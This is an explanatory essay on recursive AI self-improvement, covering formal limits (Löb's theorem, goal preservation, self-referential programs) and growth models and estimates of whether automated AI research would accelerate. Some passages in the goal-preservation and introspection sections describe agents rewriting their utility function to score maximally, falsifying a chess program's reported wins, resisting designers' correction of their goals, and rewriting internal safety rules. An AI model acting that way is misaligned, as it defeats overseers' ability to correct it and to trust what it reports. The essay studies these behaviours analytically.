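Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if its proof system, *T*, proves that opening it is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. It can't check the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the agent has not found. So it has to reason in general terms:

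1. The successor will open a valve only if *T* proves that doing so is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore open only valves that are safe to open.

The agent has to prove the second step inside *T*. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" only for sentences *S* that *T* already proves. If *T* could prove this for every sentence, it could prove it for "0 = 1". It would then prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every valve is safe.

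The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Adding the assumption that *T* is sound produces a stronger system, *T*1, which can prove that *T* is sound. *T*2 can do the same for *T*1, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*5 can approve a successor that uses *T*4, but after five replacements the agent uses *T* and can't approve another successor this way. This limits the number of self-improvement steps. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to make it more capable.

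People have been looking for ways around the obstacle ever since. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a 2015 draft on paraconsistent agents, whose logic stops a single contradiction from proving everything, and two attempts from 2018 to use probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can hand over to a successor if it expects better results than from carrying on itself, without having to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory,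 in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

The demand for proof that an agent's future reasoning is sound makes most sense for software that rewrites itself very often with nobody checking. People trust their own future reasoning without such proof, but they don't rewrite their brains thousands of times. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's judgement, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites intact is only 37 per cent. A laboratory that replaces its model twice a year would take 500 years to make that many changes, and its staff can test each model before release.

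### Keeping the same goals

A program's successor can reason perfectly and still have different goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true.

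In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the policy or utility function that it will use next. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it values the future:

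- A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time. It types the command, because every outcome will then score 1.
- An "ignorant" agent predicts its future without allowing for the effect of a rewrite on its later choices. All rewrites look equally good to it, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent predicts how a rewrite will change its behaviour, and judges the results by the utility function it has now. It leaves the command alone, because a version of itself that was always satisfied would play worse chess.

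Suppose, for illustration, that each move's reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it, and that honest play earns 0.5 a move. The future is then worth 5 in total. After the command, the hedonistic agent counts 1 per move, for a total of 10. If the altered agent would earn only 0.1 a move at chess, the realistic agent values the same change at 1 and rejects it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that are just as good by its original goals, though it can still make itself faster.

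The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do, and that the world does not react to the rewrites themselves. The second assumption could easily fail in real systems. Yampolskiy describes the "simpleton gambit", due to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent makes itself worse in exchange for a large enough reward. The theorem also does not rule out other ways of cheating. The realistic chess agent won't edit its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

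Goal preservation can also hinder improvement. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them. If it is supposed to learn its goals gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### How many steps, and how much work

None of these results bounds the number of rewrites needed to reach a good program. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, studied that number in a deliberately simple model with a finite set of programs, each of which proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program and adopts the program it proposes if that program has a better score. A program's score is the average number of further proposals the system will need before it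 reaches the best program in the set.

Wang gives an example with four programs. One proposes each of the four with equal probability, so on its own it needs four proposals on average to find the best. Another proposes the best program three times out of four. If the system can switch from the first of these to the second during the search, the average falls to about 2.7 proposals.

Wang then simulated random catalogues of up to about a million programs. The average number of proposals grew roughly with the logarithm of the catalogue's size, so each doubling added about the same number. Blind guessing in the largest catalogue would take about a million attempts on average. But Wang calculated the scores in advance, which took more work than searching the whole catalogue for the best program. The model therefore shows that self-improvement can take few steps if the system already has scores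 for how good programs are at finding better ones. It doesn't show that the whole process takes little computation, and Wang leaves open what happens when the scores are noisy or biased. AI developers don't start with such scores, which is one reason they need so much experimental compute.

Yampolskiy reports a more pessimistic bound, which Mahoney proved. In a chain of self-improving programs, the information the *n*th program has beyond the first grows at most logarithmically with *n*. This is because anyone with the first program could recreate the *n*th by running the chain and stopping at *n*, so the first program and the number *n* completely describe it. A million improvements would add at most about 20 bits, and a billion about 30.

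This applies only to a closed, deterministic program. One that runs experiments or reads new data can take in any amount of information. Even in a closed program, information is a poor measure of ability. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to finish. A version that found the same moves in a second would be far more useful, yet contain hardly any more information in Mahoney's sense.

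Yampolskiy also offers a short argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that does, then the rewriting was part of a solution, and the program could already solve the problem. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". A program that would need a thousand years to answer a question directly might spend a day rewriting itself and an hour answering.

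His other limits are less formal, but two of them could make later steps harder. Bugs too small to notice may build up over generations until they distort the system's judgement of its successors. The system's complexity may also grow faster than its ability to understand itself. Both are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how soon either would matter.

### A program that contains its own description

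Yampolskiy also argues that a system would need all of its memory to hold a model of itself, leaving none to record the result. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, avoids part of this problem. It stores a template and the instructions for filling it in, so it can regenerate its full text without storing a complete copy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to a program that reads its own source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and writes a modified successor. This program still needs spare memory and time for the simulation.

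They conjecture that there is an "introspection threshold": a system can keep improving itself recursively only if it starts with this kind of working self-description. They prove several results about the idealised program, though not that its performance will keep rising:

- Some sequence of rewrites leads from it to any other program. But the proof gets there by counting through all possible texts in order, which could take on the order of 2^1000 rewrites for a program of 1,000 bits.
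- No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary successor performs better. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by judging only a limited stretch of simulated behaviour, so a flaw that appears later would go unnoticed.
- If the program accepts only rewrites that come with a Gödel machine's kind of proof, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. It would then face the same cost of finding proofs.

The first result also means that the program can rewrite any safety rule inside it. An unconditional limit has to be somewhere the program cannot write, such as separate hardware or an outside organisation. This is compatible with the theorem about realistic agents, under which the agents could erase their goals but would choose not to.

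Zhang and colleagues doubt that today's language models have crossed the threshold, partly because there is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. But their proof that a self-description is necessary assumes that the system gets none of its own code from outside. An AI agent at a company can read the training code from a disk, edit it and start a new training run without containing a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues would count this as dependence on external scaffolding, which is fair, but the next model could still be better at the same job.

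## Growth models of AI that does AI research

Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to model growth in whole economies. His model assumes that research keeps getting harder, and technology grows exponentially in it because the population, and with it the number of researchers, also grows exponentially. Given an estimate of how much research each improvement takes, a growth model can be used to calculate how quickly improvements to AI would follow one another. It doesn't help judge a particular change to an AI system, which is what the theorems about self-rewriting programs try to do.

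For AI, the equation is

rate of improvement = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is the research effort under way at the time, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents describe how research works:

- λ is the payoff from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Real researchers duplicate some of one another's work, which pushes λ below 1.
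- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the percentage gain that a fixed team makes in a month falls by about β per cent.

Dividing the first by the second gives the returns to research, r = λ/β.

With a fixed team, growth slows down for any β above zero. AI changes this because the team is no longer fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI expands the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. In the simplest version, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does.

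### How long each doubling takes

Suppose λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are there to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | Efficiency grows by the same amount each month |
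| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | Growth accelerates towards infinity |

When r is 2, the first ten doublings take just under 20 months and make AI about a thousand times more efficient. The tenth doubling takes eight days and the twentieth takes six hours. This growth is singular because infinitely many doublings would take only about 20.5 months in total.

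When research is hard to do in parallel, the process slows but the threshold stays the same. For other values of λ, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so r = 1 still gives steady growth. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, the doublings add up to about 38 months instead of 20. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that such limits matter.

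Much of the debate is about r because forecasters may be able to measure it. As Epoch AI explains, they usually reason that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, r is above 1, which is high enough for the loop to accelerate once AI supplies those inputs. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

### The general condition

So far AI has done all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers laboratories where people do part of it:

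1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.
2. Later improvements become easier or harder to find as a direct result. This is the self-feedback, and in Jones's equation its elasticity is 1−β.
3. The gain also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of capability to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of the improvement rate to capability.
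4. The sum of the two effects is the percentage change in the rate of improvement.
5. Efficiency itself is now 1 per cent higher, so its percentage growth speeds up only if the rate of improvement rose by more than 1 per cent.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

self-feedback + loop through AI capability > 1

In the worked example, the loop has a strength of 1 because research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The self-feedback is −1 when r is 0.5, zero when r is 1, and 0.5 when r is 2. Adding the loop's strength to the self-feedback gives totals of 0, 1 and 1.5, which match the slowing, steady and accelerating growth in the table.

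Suppose a laboratory employs both human and AI researchers and, to use invented numbers, its self-feedback is 0.4. One per cent more efficiency makes its AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capability speeds up improvement by 1 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, so growth slows down if nobody adds people or chips. If better AI raises that speed-up from 1 to 1.3 per cent, the total becomes 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, and growth accelerates even though humans still do some of the research.

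The same algebra shows why r above 1 is not always enough. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition to require that r times the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency exceed 1. When AI does everything, that rise is 1 per cent. If AI is only one contributor among several and the rise is 0.5 per cent, r must exceed 2.

### Growth spurts

The elasticities can change as AI improves, so a laboratory that meets the condition this year may fail it next year. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably help more with some parts of model training than others. They think this is likely to cause growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end on their own.

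Suppose training needs two processes, and their computing costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI research improves A2 but not A1. Suppose the neglected process uses 200 units of compute and the other uses 800, for a total of 1,000. Each doubling of A2 halves the compute the second process uses, so the total falls to 600, then 400, 300 and 250. Overall efficiency rises by 67 per cent, then 50, 33 and 20 per cent. It can never exceed five times its starting level, because the neglected process still uses 200 units. Each step also adds less to AI's ability to find the next one, until the loop falls below its threshold.

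A low limit on possible gains has the same effect. If the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as code that makes a trained model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many more. A burst of progress that starts with easily checked work will stall unless AI also gets better at the rest.

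Algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate even if most of the capabilities people want from AI do not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Acceleration in efficiency requires feedback only from the narrow ones. Suppose the total in their condition is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, and their growth slows. This could happen if broad capabilities depended on data that is hard to get. Progress might then be rapid in mathematics and programming but slow in messier work.

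### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, research effort is a single quantity, and enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly objects that a model in which efficiency multiplies the number of AI researchers describes an explosion of labour and leaves out what would happen if the researchers became more intelligent. Ord thinks such a model may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

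Tadepalli divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Neither is enough alone:

- Better efficiency eventually runs into the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli's formula and his estimate of how far one task can substitute for another imply that, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would multiply research capacity by only about six. At three-quarters of the tasks, the limit is about 35.
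- Better capability spreads the same compute over more tasks. If a company's chips can do as much work as its human staff, automating every task would at most double its research capacity.

Each of the two has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The lower one determines the long-run outcome. AI never takes over every task in this model, but growth can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. That also gives a way out of a growth spurt, because the neglected part can receive attention later. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on recent data, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent.

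### Chips, money and other laboratories

All of these models hold computing fixed, although better AI can help design chips and earn money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a technological feedback loop between fields of research and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. The notes to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode about the model with its co-author Anton Korinek, list software quality, hardware quality and general technological progress as factors that reinforce one another.

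Growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone. Suppose each unit of progress in software leads to 0.8 units of further progress in software and 0.3 in hardware, and each unit of progress in hardware leads to 0.8 in hardware and 0.3 in software. Progress in either field alone would die out, because 0.8 is less than 1. With both fields, each unit leads to 1.1 more in total, so progress compounds.

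Burtsev applies the same reasoning to rival laboratories. If improvements spread easily between them, the group can cross the threshold even if each laboratory alone is below it. Sharing can therefore make the whole field accelerate, even though, as Hanson argues, it makes it less likely that one project will leave the rest behind.

Cunningham and colleagues analyze how the economic loops contribute to AI acceleration. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing and data to train the next model. This loop could sustain acceleration even if algorithms never improved. Revenue also pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. A single company's revenue is enough for these loops to operate, so they can start before AI transforms the whole economy.

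Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends, in which full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produced singular growth within six years. They also found that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, a condition close to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops with the best odds are probably also the slowest, because building a chip factory takes longer than changing a training method. Even a loop that is almost certain to sustain itself could therefore take several years to matter.

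In a review of the literature on AI and growth, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on the software loop. Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. The simulation draws four inputs at random:

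| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Payoff from parallel labour (doublings of pace per doubling of labour) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The new AI increases research labour 900-fold, but the median speed-up is only eightfold, partly because experiments need computing as well as labour, and partly because thirty copies working side by side achieve much less than thirty times as much as one. Davidson and Houlden made a simple calculation based on such limits and got a speed-up of 15 times, while estimates derived from interviews with researchers ranged from 10 to 28. They chose a lower median to be conservative.

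Estimates of the room for improvement are much more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the new AI will take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, so better methods could reduce it by that factor. They then suppose that better data and learning algorithms could beat the brain by a further factor of between ten thousand and ten billion. Nobody has measured either factor, and they call the room for improvement a massive remaining uncertainty.

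From there the calculation follows the doubling-time rule, with the payoff from parallel labour in place of λ. Software cannot improve for ever, so r falls by an equal step at each doubling and reaches zero when no room is left. The results are:

| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least ten years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

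Davidson and Houlden warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

With every input at its median, the rule's speed comes mostly from the initial eightfold speed-up. By their estimate, software has recently doubled about every three months, so the speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. After eight doublings, r has fallen below 1 and the pace has risen by only about a sixth. The first year contains about 26 doublings, worth slightly more than three years of overall progress on their assumption that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing. A company that kept its initial eightfold speed-up, with no feedback and no limits, would complete 32 doublings in that year.

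At the median, nearly all of the compression comes from the one-off arrival of the new AI, and very little from AI repeatedly improving its own research ability. This feedback matters much more for compressing ten years into one, which requires returns to stay high until software is close to its limits, and those limits to be far away. Someone who doubts that the feedback can sustain itself could therefore accept the three-year result and reject the ten-year one.

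Davidson and Houlden point out that their simulation errs in both directions. Growth in computing would make progress faster than in the simulation, but weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements before the simulation starts, which would slow progress. They also ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up gradually, and their main conclusion held.

In another version, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and developers use some of their software gains to shorten them. This changed each probability by at most about two percentage points. However, this version assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

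### The time around the loop

Ord challenges the assumption in equations like Jones's that improvement is continuous, with each gain speeding up research as soon as someone finds it. Real gains have to go around a loop before they do this, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose the rate of improvement equals the square of capability, and capability starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If gains instead arrive only at the end of each cycle, with one cycle per unit of time, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows very quickly but is still finite after any number of cycles.

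Ord proves that growth is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The condition on gains is easier to meet, since adding the same small amount every generation is enough. Generation times that halve each time, as in Solomonoff's model, have a finite total. Times of 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month, 1/4 month and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, and larger gains cannot make up for that.

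In the worked example with r at 2, the twentieth doubling would take six hours. If every cycle took at least a week and produced one doubling, growth would stop accelerating after the tenth doubling and settle at one doubling a week. Ord finds roughly this path plausible, with a period of acceleration while AI shortens the cycle, then very fast exponential growth once the cycle cannot get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

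The objection is strongest against predicted dates for a singularity, including the six-year result of Davidson and colleagues. Such a date is better read as a time by which the model must have stopped working. The objection is much weaker against the claim that AI progress could become dangerously fast, which Ord thinks is possible even with a fixed speed-up.

Singular growth depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. For this reason Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. (He also writes *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 in the same cases as λ/β, but the example with r at 2 has an exponent of 1.5.)

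Burtsev also builds the delay into the equations, and explains how a period of amplification ends. "Frontier hardness" is the rate at which research becomes less productive as capability advances. A reproduction number compares the research productivity fed back through the loop with this hardness. A small gain grows with each cycle if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

In the main version of the model, hardness rises without limit as AI approaches the best that current methods can achieve. It doubles by the halfway point and reaches five times its starting value four-fifths of the way there. If the loop's gain stayed the same, a reproduction number that started at 1.5 would fall to 0.75 at the first of these points and 0.3 at the second. Amplification therefore always ends, unless somebody invents a new approach that raises the best achievable level.

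Burtsev compares several scenarios with a baseline in which AI doesn't help with research. In the baseline, broadly competent AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. Feedback too weak to amplify anything brings broadly competent AI forward by less than 3 years and superintelligence by about 22. A short, mild period of amplification that ends well before broadly competent AI arrives cuts the gap between the two to 12 years. The strongest feedback loop cuts the gap to less than six months.

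The years are illustrative, since Burtsev chose the thresholds and the strength of the feedback loops to show different behaviour. Feedback accumulates, so it changes the timing of distant milestones much more than that of near ones. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about when AI will match human researchers and still disagree by decades about when later milestones will arrive.

### Where the models agree

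The models differ in what they count as AI progress, so a value of r from one does not transfer directly to another. They have the same kind of threshold, at which each gain adds enough to later research to offset the greater difficulty of the next gain. In the software-only models, extra people and chips from outside speed up progress but do not move the threshold. Once AI's earnings pay for the chips, computing power becomes part of the feedback loop and can help push it past the threshold.

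Full automation is not the threshold for sustained acceleration in any of these models. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate for ever while people still do some of the tasks. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case. Acceleration always ends if a bottleneck never improves, but it can continue if the bottleneck shrinks quickly enough.

The models give much less support to any particular date, or to any claim that capability will become infinite. Small differences in r near the threshold lead to completely different long-run results but would be hard to detect at first. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take 27 months when r is 0.9 and 22 months when it is 1.1, even though progress is slowing down in the first case and heading for infinity in the second. Ord doubts that anybody could tell such cases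 apart with today's rough measurements.

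## How much more research each improvement has needed

Estimates of r come from research done by people, because AI has not yet done enough research of its own to provide usable data. An estimate needs figures for output, such as the efficiency of the best algorithms each year, and for research input, such as the number of people working on them. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input.

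This follows from Jones's equation, in which the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, that growth rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast:

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

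If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. With steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as yearly research does, so this matches the earlier definition of r. People disagree about what counts as output and what counts as research.

### Chips and the wider economy

The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compared research effort with results in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In every case they studied, effort had risen steeply while research productivity had fallen. Doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

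The semiconductor figures imply a high value of r, although Thorstad cites them in his case against an intelligence explosion. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold rise in research is about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of density needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but density grew much faster than the research needed to increase it.

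The value of r is very different for the American economy as a whole. The usual measure of research output here is total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that this grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which puts r at about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate is about 0.32, which means that each doubling of productivity needs nearly nine times as much research as the last.

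Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, also checked whether the American data can support an estimate. They fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and got an r of about 0.25, close to the other figures. But research and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. They could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity, because data this favourable to an effect would turn up about 13 per cent of the time even if there were none.

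Dividing one growth rate by another gives a number whether or not one thing caused the other, as it would for productivity and restaurant meals. There are good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but this series may not measure the right research. Bloom and colleagues calculated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates. They recognized how hard it is to identify the right research, and left out the falling price of light because they couldn't count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

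### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison with AI, and the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They counted a gain of about 99 chess rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform.

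Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4, which is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The fitted model gives 0.825, which is below it. The ratio fails here because it accounts for how fast testing grew but not for how much testing there was. If developers had run the same number of tests every day, Stockfish would still have improved, and the ratio would have been infinite.

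The standard error on the chess estimate is 0.15, so a true value of 1 would be little more than one standard error away. Unlike the American productivity data, the chess data show a link between testing and progress. But developers may have run more tests when they expected improvements to be easy to find, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

For four other fields, they had only a single figure for output, an average doubling time over a period of between 4 and 21 years. They used the number of authors publishing on each subject as the research input. The method started from very broad assumptions about r, with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed them to fit the data:

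| Field | What improved | Doubling time | r (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | Data needed for training | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | Efficiency of the solver | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
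| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Efficiency of the solver | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the output figure behind it is weak. Erdil and colleagues based that figure on a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years.

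None of the ranges includes the possible error from measuring the wrong research input. In computer vision, the ratio implies that the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) doubled about every 13 months. If progress instead depended on a wider group of researchers that doubled every three years, r would be about 4. If it depended on experimental compute that doubled every six months, r would be about 0.7.

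### From past software to AI

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used these estimates to ask whether AI that had taken over AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They relied mainly on the computer vision figure of 1.4, since vision systems use the same kind of neural network training as modern AI. They gave less weight to chess, saying the algorithms studied did not depend on deep learning. That is partly wrong, because the largest jump in Stockfish's efficiency came in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.

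Eth and Davidson also mention an unpublished, preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that put r for language models at least as high as for vision. A rougher comparison, for algorithms in general, would put r at about 4, because the median algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent. They advise treating that result especially cautiously.

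The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson argue that training and running efficiency improve together. In an OpenAI study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress that the vision figure leaves out. One is work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or building a better scaffold. Anthropic had informally estimated that such work was worth about as much as tripling training compute each year, roughly the same as the gain from better training algorithms, so Eth and Davidson thought it might double r. The other is new abilities that do not show up as lower computing costs, which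 they thought might double r again. They settled on a range of about 1 to 4 for r.

Both increases depend on leaving the estimate of research input unchanged. If the original count left out the people who worked on fine-tuning and scaffolds, and that group grew faster than the rest, then including their results without counting the people would make r too high.

Eth and Davidson then reduced the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Each increase in scale may have made a new set of easy discoveries possible, which would no longer happen on fixed chips. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is near the middle of their final range, but where that range falls depends more on these adjustments than on the data. Halving r to allow for fixed chips would by itself lower the vision estimate from 1.4 to 0.7.

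They still think it at least fairly likely that AI software would accelerate after full automation. Returns to research must fall to zero at some physical limit, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. By their estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 30, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. The sooner AI takes over the research, the less r will have fallen. They also note that high returns would not be unusual in computing. Davidson had earlier put r at about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though he may have overestimated both, since factories also get cheaper with practice and scale.

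This makes a reasonable case that r could be above 1, but not that it probably is. The most recent estimate for AI itself is almost exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. They chose the effort figure because the number of researchers and the supply of chips had both grown by about that much, and they do not know how laboratories divide their spending between the two. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest figure they cite, r would be about 2.1. If efficiency tripled but research effort only doubled, r would be about 1.6.

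### A benchmark that runs out of points

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no intelligence explosion is under way. If AI were automating its own improvement, he argues, each further gain should take less human and computing effort. He finds the opposite on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The annual gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025.

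MMLU scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so annual gains have to shrink as models approach that score, however productive the research is. Suppose scores rise from 50 to 66.1 per cent in one year and from 88 to 91.6 per cent in a later year. The gain is 16.1 points in the first year and only 3.6 in the second, but progress is almost equal when measured by the share of remaining errors eliminated, which is 32 per cent in the first year and 30 per cent in the second.

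Counting errors may not be the right measure either. The last few questions may be unusually hard, or the answer key may be wrong, so even a perfect model would appear to have stopped improving. Erdil and colleagues face a similar choice in measuring any output, because the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on whether they use a number or its logarithm. They recommend a scale on which exponential growth in research eventually produces exponential growth in output, but a percentage score can't grow exponentially for long.

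The spending figures have problems too. El Louadi takes them from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey, using different sources for different years, and the 2025 figure is a projection. PitchBook and CB Insights mainly track investment in companies, which also pays for sales staff, offices and running products for customers. The series would also need adjusting for the falling price of computing.

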